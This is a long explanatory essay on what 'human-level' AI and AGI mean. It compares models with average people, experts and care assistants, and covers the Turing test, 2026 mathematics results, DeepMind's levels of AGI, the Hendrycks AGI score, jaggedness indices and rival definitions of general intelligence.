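# Human-level reasoning and economic usefulness in AI: what comparison with average people shows

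## The question and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a machine with broad rather than narrow ability. Researchers and companies disagree about how broad and how good that ability has to be, and about whom to compare the machine with. Many compare it with an ordinary person, which is no longer a simple standard in 2026.

A language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text, which takes in text and produces it) can now solve problems in research mathematics that almost no human can solve. Yet it cannot do the job of a care assistant, who helps old or disabled people to wash, dress, eat and move around, and who may have failed algebra at school. Some people conclude that the model is generally intelligent because it reasons better than most humans, while others conclude that it isn't, since it cannot do ordinary jobs.

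Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* gives an everyday argument for calling the model intelligent. A friend of the writer says that humanlike intelligence has already arrived, because most people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike, perhaps superhuman. The mathematics writer Kit Yates comes close to the same view in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), written a week after the announcement of an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Yates wrote that AI had overtaken humans in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". Moving from this claim about mathematics to one about general intelligence requires a further premise, that whoever can do the hardest thing can also do easier things. This is usually true of people, and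 a number theorist can nearly always read a bus timetable. Whether it is true of machines is in dispute, because the tasks people find hardest may not be the hardest for machines, as with a pocket calculator, which multiplies better than anyone but can do nothing else.

People who think AI has reached human level often complain that sceptics keep changing the standard. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued, as Scientific American reports, that people redefine "real intelligence" whenever a machine gains an ability they had thought uniquely human. The standard example is chess, which people treated as a test of thinking until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and then gave less weight. Vanity may explain some of that change. But Deep Blue could only play chess, so the match also showed that a machine can win at chess without most of the other abilities a human player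 has.

The opposite conclusion, drawn from AI's failure at jobs, is also flawed because it treats failure at a job as a failure of intelligence. A mathematician with two broken wrists could not work a care assistant's shift either, but her reasoning would be unaffected. An AI system may be kept out of a job because it lacks hands or legal permission, because nobody is willing to answer for its mistakes, or because it costs more than a worker's wage. The argument is stronger for desk work, where the lack of a body explains much less of the failure.

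Both conclusions treat a phrase like "better than the average human" as if its meaning were clear. In the preprint *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) points out that the phrase leaves open at least three choices: which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort. Aguilera Briones then uses rival families of definition to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on performance. It failed under those based on levels of capability, scores across the range of abilities psychologists measure, or efficiency in learning new skills. It was undecided under definitions based on paid work, because evidence that the systems had replaced labour was lacking. Under a sixth position, the claim has no yes-or-no answer. One person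 did all the scoring, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts now deserve little weight, but the variation among them is harder to dismiss.

### The vocabulary

*Reasoning* means drawing a conclusion from what one already knows, through steps that support it. If the kitchen light is out but the hall light on the same circuit still works, a person can reason that the bulb has failed rather than the fuse. A proof in number theory is the same kind of reasoning, but much longer.

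*General intelligence* is the ability to reason and learn across many different kinds of problem, including unfamiliar ones. For example, a person shows general intelligence by moving to a new town and working out within a week both the bus routes and why a neighbour is offended. An *uneven profile* of abilities is one that is far above human level in some areas and far below it in others. Many writers call this "jagged".

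A *test* is a set of problems with a rule for marking the answers, such as the theory paper that learner drivers sit. It samples an ability but leaves most of it unmeasured, which is why learners also take a practical test. Psychologists separate competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they did on the occasion. The two can differ, since a good driver may fail because of a fever.

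The *comparison group* is the people whose performance serves as the standard. A woman who runs ten kilometres in fifty minutes is fast among her neighbours but slow at the athletics club. A *human baseline* is the score that a stated group of people gets on a test under stated conditions.

A *task* is one piece of work with a definable result, such as filling in a medication chart. A *job* is a changing set of tasks, with responsibility for the whole. A care assistant fills in the chart, but she also moves a man from his bed to his chair, notices that a woman who always finishes her tea has left it, and decides whether to call the nurse. Software that fills in the chart saves her some minutes, but she still has to do the rest of the job.

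*Economic usefulness* is the value a system adds to production, minus the costs of running, checking and correcting it. If a program translates a contract in ten seconds but a lawyer must then compare every line with the original, the program may save almost nothing.

*Embodiment* means having a body that senses and acts in the physical world. Carrying a full cup upstairs, for example, requires one. *Grounding* is the connection between words or symbols and the things they are about. A person who has never tasted anything sour, and who learns from a dictionary that "sour" means "acid" and "acid" means "sour", still does not know how a lemon tastes. Embodiment is an obvious way to get grounding, but people disagree about whether it is the only way.

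### Turing's imitation game

The practice of judging a machine by typed conversation goes back to the British mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he thought the question "Can machines think?" was too loose to answer. Settling it by how people commonly use the words would amount to an opinion poll, which he called absurd, so he replaced the question with a game.

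In Turing's game, an interrogator questions a man and a woman in another room, known only as X and Y, and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to cause a wrong answer. The woman tries to help, but her help has little effect because the man can type anything she can. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing's substitute question is whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. The human baseline is therefore the rate at which a man deceives the interrogator, although Turing did not specify how clever or practised the man should be. In the simpler, familiar form of the Turing test, a judge exchanges text with an unseen person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed this version decisively in 2025, and the result received little news coverage.

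Turing wanted the answers typewritten, ideally over a teleprinter, a device that sends typed messages down a wire, so that tones of voice would not help the interrogator. His sample question is about the length of X's hair. The man replies that it is shingled, with the longest strands about nine inches, and the interrogator cannot see him to check. Turing thought the game had the merit of drawing "a fairly sharp line" between people's physical and intellectual abilities. He did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in a beauty contest, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. Nobody in 1950 claimed to be able to make artificial skin that would pass for human, and Turing saw little point in giving it to a thinking machine even if someone could.

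Turing's decision to separate intellectual from physical ability left most of a care assistant's work out of the imitation game. An interrogator may ask how to help a heavy man out of a bath, and a good typed answer earns full credit. A machine could therefore pass without being able to physically help the man, and by Turing's standard this is not a defect in the test. But the separation is clear only to the extent that words can convey whatever intelligence is involved in knowing how to lift someone.

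### The state of the results in late 2026

Among the abilities Turing classed as intellectual, mathematics advanced furthest. FrontierMath is a collection of extremely hard problems maintained by the research group Epoch AI. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its model of that name, gives a score of 98% on Tier 4, the top level. On 10 November, five physicists whom OpenAI had asked to judge the work said they were satisfied that another of its models had proved the first half of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical footing of particle physics, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Two organisations that specialise in computer-checked proof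 certified it the next day, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The FrontierMath figure needs some care because it is the company's own. In Epoch AI's tests of earlier OpenAI models, scores on Tier 4 rose steeply, from 13% for GPT-5 Pro (reported in *FrontierMath Tier 4*) to 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI also paid for the benchmark, and at the time of those tests it had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not. One would expect the opposite if access had inflated the score, though with so few problems the gap may be chance. The comparison did not include Astra, but leaked answers alone are unlikely to explain such a steep rise in scores.

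The model's share of the Riemann proof is less clear. Alpöge holds a doctorate in mathematics from Princeton and had dreamt of this problem since college. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that many mathematicians see the result as a preview of "centaur science", in which person and machine find together what neither could find alone. Alpöge says he guided Claude towards the right approach, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Their collaboration is a poor basis for comparing a machine with an average person, because Alpöge is a very unusual person.

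No one has yet understood the proof in the ordinary way, either. Alpöge published about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for checking proofs. A small program called the kernel tests each step against basic logical axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that people have written the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another. This gives strong grounds for believing the theorem, but it does not give mathematicians an explanation they can read, and Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* notes that none exists so far. A Cambridge-led team had already found that autumn that the Lean code for OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, another famous open question, does not match the accompanying paper, though the team's leader thinks the code does contain a valid solution,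 according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

In mathematics too, completing a task is different from doing a whole job. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes a newspaper comment that the "mere act of producing the proofs was never the whole job", because the job includes the understanding that lets others build on a result. The model has done the part of a mathematician's work that looked hardest, but mathematicians still have a good deal to do.

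### Four questions in one puzzle

The mathematician and the care assistant pull in different directions partly because the puzzle runs several questions together.

"Human-level" has no fixed meaning until someone names the group of humans used for comparison. In algebra, matching the care assistant is a low standard, while matching Alpöge is a very high one. Some definitions of AGI set a different standard by naming a percentile of skilled adults. If the group isn't named, two people can agree on every score and still disagree about whether the machine has reached human level.

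When a person does well on a test, the examiner interprets the score using background knowledge about people, most of it unstated. A machine can give the same answers without the other abilities a person would bring to them, so near-perfect scores on Tier 4 or the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 do not establish how far its abilities extend.

The value of work is a question for economics more than for psychology. OpenAI's charter ties AGI to outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work", but the economic value of work is different from its mental difficulty. In The Week's round-up, the mathematician Hannah Fry worries that pure mathematics may become something people do for joy, with little economic value to justify funding it. Helping a man out of a bath requires no advanced reasoning, but his family will pay for that help regularly.

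The role of the body raises two questions that are easy to confuse. One is whether a mind needs a body to be generally intelligent, or for its words to mean anything. The other is how much paid work requires someone to be physically present. Even if a philosopher showed that intelligence needs no body, some paid work would still require physical presence.

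## Which human the comparison means

Most published definitions of AGI refer to humans without saying which ones. The policy researcher Helen Toner has listed several, including OpenAI's "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" and Google DeepMind's "AI that's at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, complained in 2025 that everyone agrees AGI has something to do with human-level tasks, but nobody agrees whether that means expert or average performance (reprinted in OODA Loop's *On Jagged AGI*).

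Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) point out that the singular "a human" is also ambiguous. Their Nature article, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argues that AGI already exists.

### Three readings of "a human"

The claim that a machine can do what a human can do may mean that it matches one ordinary individual, such as the care assistant, on every task in an agreed list. Under this individual reading, the care assistant's weaknesses count as well as her strengths, so if she failed algebra, the machine may fail it too.

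She may instead mean the middle score on each task. An examiner gives all the tasks to the same group of people, finds the median for each task (the score with half the group above it and half below), and checks whether the machine reaches every median. The person with the median score in mental arithmetic probably doesn't also have the median score in map reading, so there may be no human with all the scores the machine has to match.

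Someone comparing AI with humans may also mean the best expert at each task, such as a tax lawyer for tax and a cardiologist for heart disease. An imaginary person with all of those experts' abilities would be a composite expert.

Part of the confusion comes from the order of "some" and "every". Two sentences look alike:

- Some person can do every task. In symbols: ∃p ∀t, p can do t.
- For every task, some person can do it. In symbols: ∀t ∃p, p can do t.

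If one person can do every task, then every task has someone who can do it, but the reverse does not follow. Suppose a street has three residents. Ruth can fill in a tax return, Omar can translate a letter from Arabic, and Lena can find the error in a spreadsheet, but none of them can do the others' tasks. A machine that can do the tax return and the translation can do more of these tasks than any one resident, but not everything the residents can do between them. An enthusiast who says the machine can do more than Ruth is right, and so is a sceptic who says it cannot do Lena's task.

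We can state the readings more exactly using test scores. Let m(t) be the machine's score on task t and h(p, t) be person p's score on the same task.

- Individual reading: there is an ordinary person p such that m(t) ≥ h(p, t) for every task t.
- Median reading: for every task t, m(t) is at least the median of h(p, t) across the group.
- Composite-expert reading: for every task t and every person p, m(t) ≥ h(p, t).

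If "human-level" means matching an ordinary individual, the definition depends heavily on the word "ordinary", because a machine can always match someone who is weak enough. Using a composite of experts as the standard avoids this problem, but no human could meet it.

The essay *Keep the Future Human* deals with the problem by giving different standards different names. A "human-competitive" system performs tasks at average human level and sometimes above it. An "expert-competitive" system performs most tasks at expert level, with limited autonomy. Only "full" AGI can do roughly all human intellectual tasks, on its own, at or beyond expert level. Labels like these could help people find out whether they disagree about what a system can do or about what a term means.

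### How rare it is to be average at everything

Few ordinary people reach the median in everything, so a machine that did would be less ordinary than it sounds. A small calculation shows this, though only as an illustration. It assumes ten abilities, each normally distributed (following a bell curve), with correlations chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Here, a correlation of 0 means that knowing one of a person's abilities gives no information about another, and a correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall exactly together.

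If the ten abilities are independent, the probability that a person is at or above the median in all of them is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, the same as tossing ten heads in a row. If the abilities correlate perfectly, anyone above the median in one is above it in all ten, so half of people meet the standard.

The case in between, where every pair of abilities correlates at 0.5, has a neat solution. Take eleven independent draws from the standard normal distribution, Z₀, Z₁ and so on up to Z₁₀, and let a person's abilities be

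Xᵢ = (Zᵢ − Z₀)/√2, for i = 1 to 10.

Dividing by √2 keeps the variance of each ability at 1. Any two abilities share only Z₀, so their covariance is half the variance of Z₀, or 1/2, which is also their correlation because each ability has a variance of 1. The median of each ability is zero, so a person is above the median in all ten exactly when Z₀ is the smallest of the eleven draws. Each draw is equally likely to be the smallest, so the probability is 1/11, about 9%.

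The same argument shows that a person is equally likely to be above the median in any number of abilities from zero to ten, since this number is the number of draws that exceed Z₀. One person in eleven is below the median in everything, and nine in eleven are above it in some abilities and below it in others.

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, though the correlation is not perfect. Treating the scores as independent therefore underestimates how many people reach the median in all ten abilities, but the true share is still less than half. A machine that reached all ten medians would have average scores and unusual breadth.

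The effect becomes extreme when the standard is raised. If the abilities were independent, one person in ten billion would be at or above the 90th percentile in all ten, which is fewer than one person alive today. If the abilities were perfectly correlated, it would be one in ten. Few or no humans would therefore meet a definition that requires expert performance in every ability.

### Percentiles of skilled adults

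The best-known attempt to fix the comparison group came from Google DeepMind. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, ranked systems by performance and, separately, by generality (how wide a range of tasks they cover). The performance scale has six levels, which Morris (2024), in *Levels of AGI*, lists in a summary:

| Level | Name | Performance required |
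|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | None |
| 1 | Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| 2 | Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3 | Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4 | Virtuoso, later renamed Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5 | Superhuman | Better than all humans |

From Level 2 upwards, the percentiles refer only to "skilled" adults, meaning those who have the skill in question, so English writing is measured against people who are literate and fluent in English. Suppose that a fifth of adults can program, and that everyone else would score below them on a programming test. The median programmer would then be at the 90th percentile of all adults, so a "Competent" system, though only average among programmers, would outperform nine adults in ten.

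The word "most", however, loosens the requirement. A general system qualifies for a level if it reaches the required percentile on most cognitive tasks, so it may fall short on quite a few. Morris and colleagues think physical ability makes a system more general, but they do not require it for AGI. They do require metacognitive abilities, such as learning a new task or knowing when to ask a human for help. The comparison would therefore include the care assistant's judgement about whether to call the nurse, but not her ability to lift a man out of a bath.

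In September 2023, "Levels of AGI" placed ChatGPT and its rivals at "Emerging AGI", judging them competent at short essays and simple coding but not at most other things. That rating is now out of date, but the paper's sorting of other people's definitions is still useful. Several well-known definitions fit best at "Competent" (the 50th percentile), including that of Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who helped to popularise the term AGI. The definition in OpenAI's charter, based on economically valuable work, fits better at "Exceptional" (the 99th percentile). Two people can therefore mean very different levels of performance when they say "AGI".

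Google DeepMind changed the comparison group in March 2026. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (a high-school diploma in the United States). They want a wide range of people who also have the knowledge that real-world tasks require. These adults would take the same tests as the machine, with the same instructions and access to the same tools.

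The framework divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Physical ability is less clearly separated than in 2023, because the detailed list under generation includes motor control, meaning control of a body or a robot's moving parts.

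Burnell and colleagues would place a machine at a percentile of the human sample in each of ten faculties. If it is above the median in all ten, they write, it matches the cognitive capabilities of "at least 50% of the human sample". This is true of each faculty separately, but not of whole people. A machine exactly at the median in every faculty outperforms half the sample in reasoning and half in memory, but the two halves are not made up of the same people. It matches a whole person only if it equals or beats her in all ten faculties. If the faculties correlate at 0.5, as in the illustration above, it does this for only one person in eleven, the one who is below the median in everything.

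The discrepancy almost disappears at the 99th percentile. No more than 1% of people can beat a machine at that level in any given faculty, so no more than 10% can beat it in at least one of the ten, however the faculties are correlated. The machine therefore matches at least nine in ten people in all ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues say that it can match "almost anyone", which is roughly right.

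Nobody can yet say where current models would fall on this scale. The paper's profiles are hypothetical, and by its account existing tests leave large gaps in coverage of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026) launched a hackathon to build the missing evaluations when they announced the framework.

### The well-educated adult

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) published scores in *A Definition of AGI*, which defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at them. Their list of ten broad abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100% means AGI. They leave out motor skills and touch because they aim to measure the mind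 rather than limbs or sensors.

| Ability (out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
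| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 knows a great many facts, but it scores zero for long-term memory storage because the test measures whether it keeps new information from recent experience, such as the gist of a film or a correction a user made last week. A colleague who had read every textbook but forgot each day's events overnight would have the same problem and would need the same instructions every morning.

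In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still listed results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% does not measure the models of late 2026. It is especially risky to assume that the zero still applies to them.

"Well-educated" is also imprecise. *Have We Reached AGI?* (2024) cites US Census figures showing that 37% of adults aged 25 and over had at least a bachelor's degree in 2022, and 9% had not finished high school. If "well-educated" means having a bachelor's degree, it describes a minority of these adults, while the baseline that Burnell and colleagues propose would include about nine-tenths of them. *Have We Reached AGI?* sets out to compare AI with the average American, but it treats the share with degrees as a key benchmark even though most American adults do not have a degree.

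Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly reject the composite expert as their standard. They say they are measuring abilities that well-educated people frequently have, not a "superhuman aggregate" of everything such people know between them. This standard is much lower, but it has a milder version of the same problem. Their sample questions include the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture. Many educated adults could answer one of these, but few could answer all three. The framework also covers calculus, keeping a musical beat and recalling the layout of a design. A lawyer who has forgotten her calculus would score below 100%, though nobody would doubt her general intelligence. A perfect score seems to describe a composite of educated adults, and there may be no real person who matches it.

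### What an average score conceals

The total score is an average across ten abilities, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Two imaginary systems could both score 90%, one with nine points out of ten in every ability and the other with full marks in nine abilities and zero in memory storage. An employer who wanted a system to learn the habits of an office over several months could use only the first.

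The average of the ten scores more than doubled between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but the lowest score shows no progress because each model scored zero on at least one of the ten.

The minimum also has faults, because it depends on how one divides the mind into abilities. If memory storage and memory retrieval were a single ability, GPT-5 would score 4 out of 20 on it. Its lowest score would then be 20%, while GPT-4's would still be zero because of its other zeros. The minimum would then show an improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5, although neither model had changed. Hendrycks and colleagues also chose to weight the abilities equally, to favour breadth.

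The quotation researcher Garson O'Toole (2026) traces the use of "jagged" for such uneven profiles to a 2023 paper co-written by Mollick. The paper described a "jagged technological frontier" between tasks that AI does easily and tasks that seem similarly difficult but that it cannot do. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote of "jagged intelligence" in 2024. By April 2025, Mollick was calling the best models of the day "Jagged AGI" (quoted in Willison 2025), meaning that they were superhuman in many areas but unreliable enough that it often took a human expert to know where they worked.

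People's abilities are uneven too, as the ten-abilities calculation suggests. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, therefore compare a machine with an aggregate of people and call it jagged only to the extent that its pattern of strengths differs from theirs. They hold that the floor of a system's abilities, not their average, determines its level of AGI. A second number describes the unevenness above that floor.

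To get that number, they first turn each test score into a z-score:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ

where xᵢ is the machine's score on task i, μᵢ is the human average and σᵢ is the human standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores spread. A z-score of 1 means one standard deviation above the human average. They cap the values at a limit such as plus or minus 3, so that one enormous strength does not swamp everything else. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the machine's z-scores. It is zero if the machine is better than people by the same amount at everything, or worse by the same amount.

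Their worked example uses two tests and two Google models that have since been replaced, so it is useful here only to show the method. One test is the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, where the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, which is 1.99 standard deviations above the average. On the other test, a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-1, people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. The model scored 41%, which is 1.02 standard deviations below the average. The two z-scores, 1.99 and −1.02, have a mean of 0.49, and a person slightly better than average at both tests could have the same mean. The jaggedness index, which measures how much the z-scores differ, is 1.50. For the next model, Gemini 3 Pro, the z-scores were 2.29 and 0.47, and the index fell to 0.91.

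The paper does not calculate how unusual such a gap would be in a human, but the earlier assumption of a 0.5 correlation allows a rough estimate. Under that assumption, the difference between a person's z-scores on the two tests has a standard deviation of 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores differed by 3.01, a gap that fewer than three people in a thousand would equal or exceed. Gemini 3 Pro's differed by 1.82, which about seven people in a hundred would equal or exceed. On these two tests, at least, the newer model was more capable and had a more humanlike balance of abilities.

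The two bars in the example's profile also compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with different groups of people. Morris and colleagues describe the AIME baseline as expert performance, while the ARC-AGI-1 baseline is a general human one. Ordinary adults would do much worse on the AIME than students who had qualified for it. If they did badly enough for the model's mathematics score to reach the cap of 3, its index would rise from 1.50 to about 2.0 with no change to the model.

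### How the standard moves forecasts

The choice of comparison group also affects when a forecaster should expect AGI. Adam Khoja, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, has forecast when AI will match a well-educated adult. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) took GPT-5's score to suggest that AI was already halfway to AGI, and expected ordinary research and engineering to achieve most of the remaining progress. In the same piece, Khoja gave a 50% chance of an AGI Score of at least 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later said that newer models had made him more confident.

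There is little reason to think that each point is an equal step, as "halfway" implies. Of the 43 points that GPT-5 lacked, ten were for memory storage, where two generations of models had gained nothing. To reach 95%, a system can lose only five points in total, so it needs at least half marks in every ability, including memory storage. A score near the top of the scale therefore leaves much less room for a serious weakness in any one ability than a score of 57% does.

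A second hypothetical forecaster has a far stricter definition, under which a system is AGI only if it is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It would have to outperform most accountants at accounting, most lawyers at law and most translators at translation. This standard is a slightly relaxed version of the composite expert, and it is based on occupations rather than the mental abilities used in Khoja's scale.

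This imaginary forecaster could expect such a system in about 2050 and also accept Khoja's forecast for the educated adult without contradicting herself, although she and Khoja would seem to disagree by more than twenty years.

Her date may also depend on a condition, whereas Khoja's 50% is unconditional. For example, if she gives AGI in her sense an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and 2050 is her median date only if it does, then her chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%. The date by which she gives it a 50% chance, which is the one comparable to Khoja's 2028, would then be later than 2050.

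## Whether the ordinary person sets the bar for general intelligence

Almost everyone would call a care assistant who failed algebra generally intelligent, even though she would not meet Khoja's standard of a well-educated adult, let alone that of a professional at the 90th percentile. Chen and colleagues' case for AGI depends on this judgment. They argue that if "generally intelligent" fits a person with ordinary abilities, it should also fit a machine that shows as much ability as that person.

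They start from a common informal definition, under which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Philosophers debated the article on the day it came out, in the comments to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, and several of the objections below come from there. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Ordinary people have general intelligence.
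2. They have it because their abilities are broad enough and deep enough, although nobody's abilities are complete or free of error.
3. Current language models show at least as much breadth and depth.
4. General intelligence is therefore the best explanation of what the models do, as it is for people.

Erika Johnson, who wrote about the argument for the University of California, describes breadth as ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Depth is strong performance in those domains rather than superficial acquaintance with them. Chen and his co-authors also say that general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every task, a humanlike way of thinking, or abilities beyond those of any human. An octopus can control its eight arms independently, for instance, but nobody considers human intelligence inferior because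 people lack this ability.

The evidence for the models falls into three levels. The lowest level covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a test at Chen and his co-authors' own university, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The expert level includes gold medals at olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several subjects. The highest level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. In February 2026, Chen and his co-authors thought the best models had reached the lower two levels, and that this was already more than people ask of one another. The mathematical proofs of that autumn are also relevant to the highest level, though a human mathematician guided at least one of them.

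### Standards that most people would pass

Shane Legg of DeepMind had proposed a similar standard in 2023. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes him defining AGI as "better than typical human performance" on virtually all the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Typical human ability therefore sets both the level of performance required and the list of tasks, which excludes research mathematics because people can't typically do it. A system could meet Legg's definition without ever proving a new theorem. Proving one, even the Riemann hypothesis, wouldn't be enough if the system couldn't follow the plot of a film or remember last week's instructions.

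Some people who want a standard that ordinary people could meet divide AGI into three grades. "Baby AGI" can solve unfamiliar problems at a level well within the human range, even if below average. "Weak AGI" reasons as well as the average person but may lack long-term memory, perception or the ability to keep learning. "Strong AGI" can do everything the average person can do on a computer. In 2025, they thought that baby AGI already existed and that weak AGI was close. They objected to definitions that require AGI to do whatever any human can do on a computer, because "any human" includes Einstein and the standard becomes the combined abilities of many experts.

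The labels are useful for reading the argument of Chen and his co-authors, who require breadth and depth but set no exact threshold because they accept that any would be arbitrary. They rely instead on clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't. Their evidence from conversation and examinations is good for baby AGI and fairly good for weak AGI. It is much weaker for strong AGI, which also covers the parts of office work that involve remembering and learning over months.

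### Whether people are general

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that no human has general intelligence, so ordinary people don't either. In their view, humans are specialists in the tasks that mattered for survival, and we feel general only because we can't perceive our blind spots.

Goldfeder and his co-authors' favourite example is chess. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the greatest player of all time, but a program that beats him is no longer hard to write. When we call him good at chess, we mean good for a human. People walk and see without effort, but engineers have found both very hard to reproduce in machines. This contrast, known as Moravec's paradox, suggests that a task feels easy because evolution equipped us for it, whether or not it is simple. Goldfeder and his co-authors conclude that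 calling people general is circular, because we list the things people do, call the list general, and then find that people can do everything on it.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and co-author of the paper, had already said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in public that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis thought LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would do well at every problem a computer could in principle handle. He conceded that no finite system can do that, and that any practical system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it meets. He called a system general if its design could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and he compared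 the brain to a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation. Hassabis also found it more remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess than that they play it imperfectly.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people have neither kind of intelligence. They doubt that the brain is even approximately a Turing machine. They think it would matter little if it were, because people have limited time, memory and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

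Suppose a rule takes ten yes-or-no facts and returns a yes or a no. Ten facts can combine in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways, and the rule must give an answer for each combination, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, a number with 309 digits. Almost all of these rules have no pattern, and the only way to know one of them is to memorise 1,024 separate answers.

The arithmetic supports Goldfeder and his co-authors, but it also makes their standard useless for comparison, because no machine could learn more than a sliver of those rules either, and nobody would want it to. Hassabis's standard is too easy to meet. Given unlimited time and memory, a 1980s home computer with a suitable learning program would also qualify. People usually mean something between the two, which the care assistant has: the ability to cope with a wide range of problems that somebody cares about, in a reasonable time and with an ordinary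 memory.

Chen and his co-authors don't try to refute the view that even humans lack general intelligence. They call it coherent and interesting but too remote from most debate about AI, in a passage that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran quotes in the Daily Nous discussion. They could concede more, because Chen told the university that current models have general intelligence "insofar as individual humans possess" it, and that conditional claim would hold even if nobody possessed it. Goldfeder and his co-authors argue against the word "general" and propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the ability to learn to exceed humans at anything humans do and at other useful tasks. But they have not shown that the care assistant has something the models lack.

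### Whether breadth and depth are enough

Marcus objected to Legg's definition because it measures success against people, who are often unreliable. He compared aiming to beat the average person to lowering a basketball rim from ten feet to seven. Humans are bad at multiplying long numbers, but he would never buy a calculator that was merely better than the average human, or even the best human, because he expects a calculator to be right every time. Similarly, he argued, a person who asks a chatbot for a biography expects facts.

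This is a good argument about what to buy but a weaker one about intelligence, because the calculator is reliable without having general intelligence, and the care assistant has general intelligence but may be hopeless at long multiplication. Johnson reports a related reply from Chen and his co-authors, who say that industry leaders often set standards by what would be profitable, and so demand a perfect reliability that we require of no individual person. Profitability may result from general intelligence, but it doesn't define it. They answer the objection that models invent facts by saying that people also have false memories and cognitive biases, and often assert them confidently.

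Marcus makes a better point almost in passing when he writes that a generally intelligent system should do what people ask of it, decline what it can't do, and know the difference. Suppose two assistants each answer a hundred questions. One gets 90 right and says it is unsure about the other ten. The other gets 92 right and is equally confident about all hundred. The second scores higher, but someone who needs correct answers must check all of its answers but only ten of the first assistant's. Ordinary people are fairly good at knowing the limits of their knowledge, and an average score can hide the lack of this ability. Breadth and depth should include it, so Chen and his co-authors would need to show that models have it, beyond observing that people also make mistakes.

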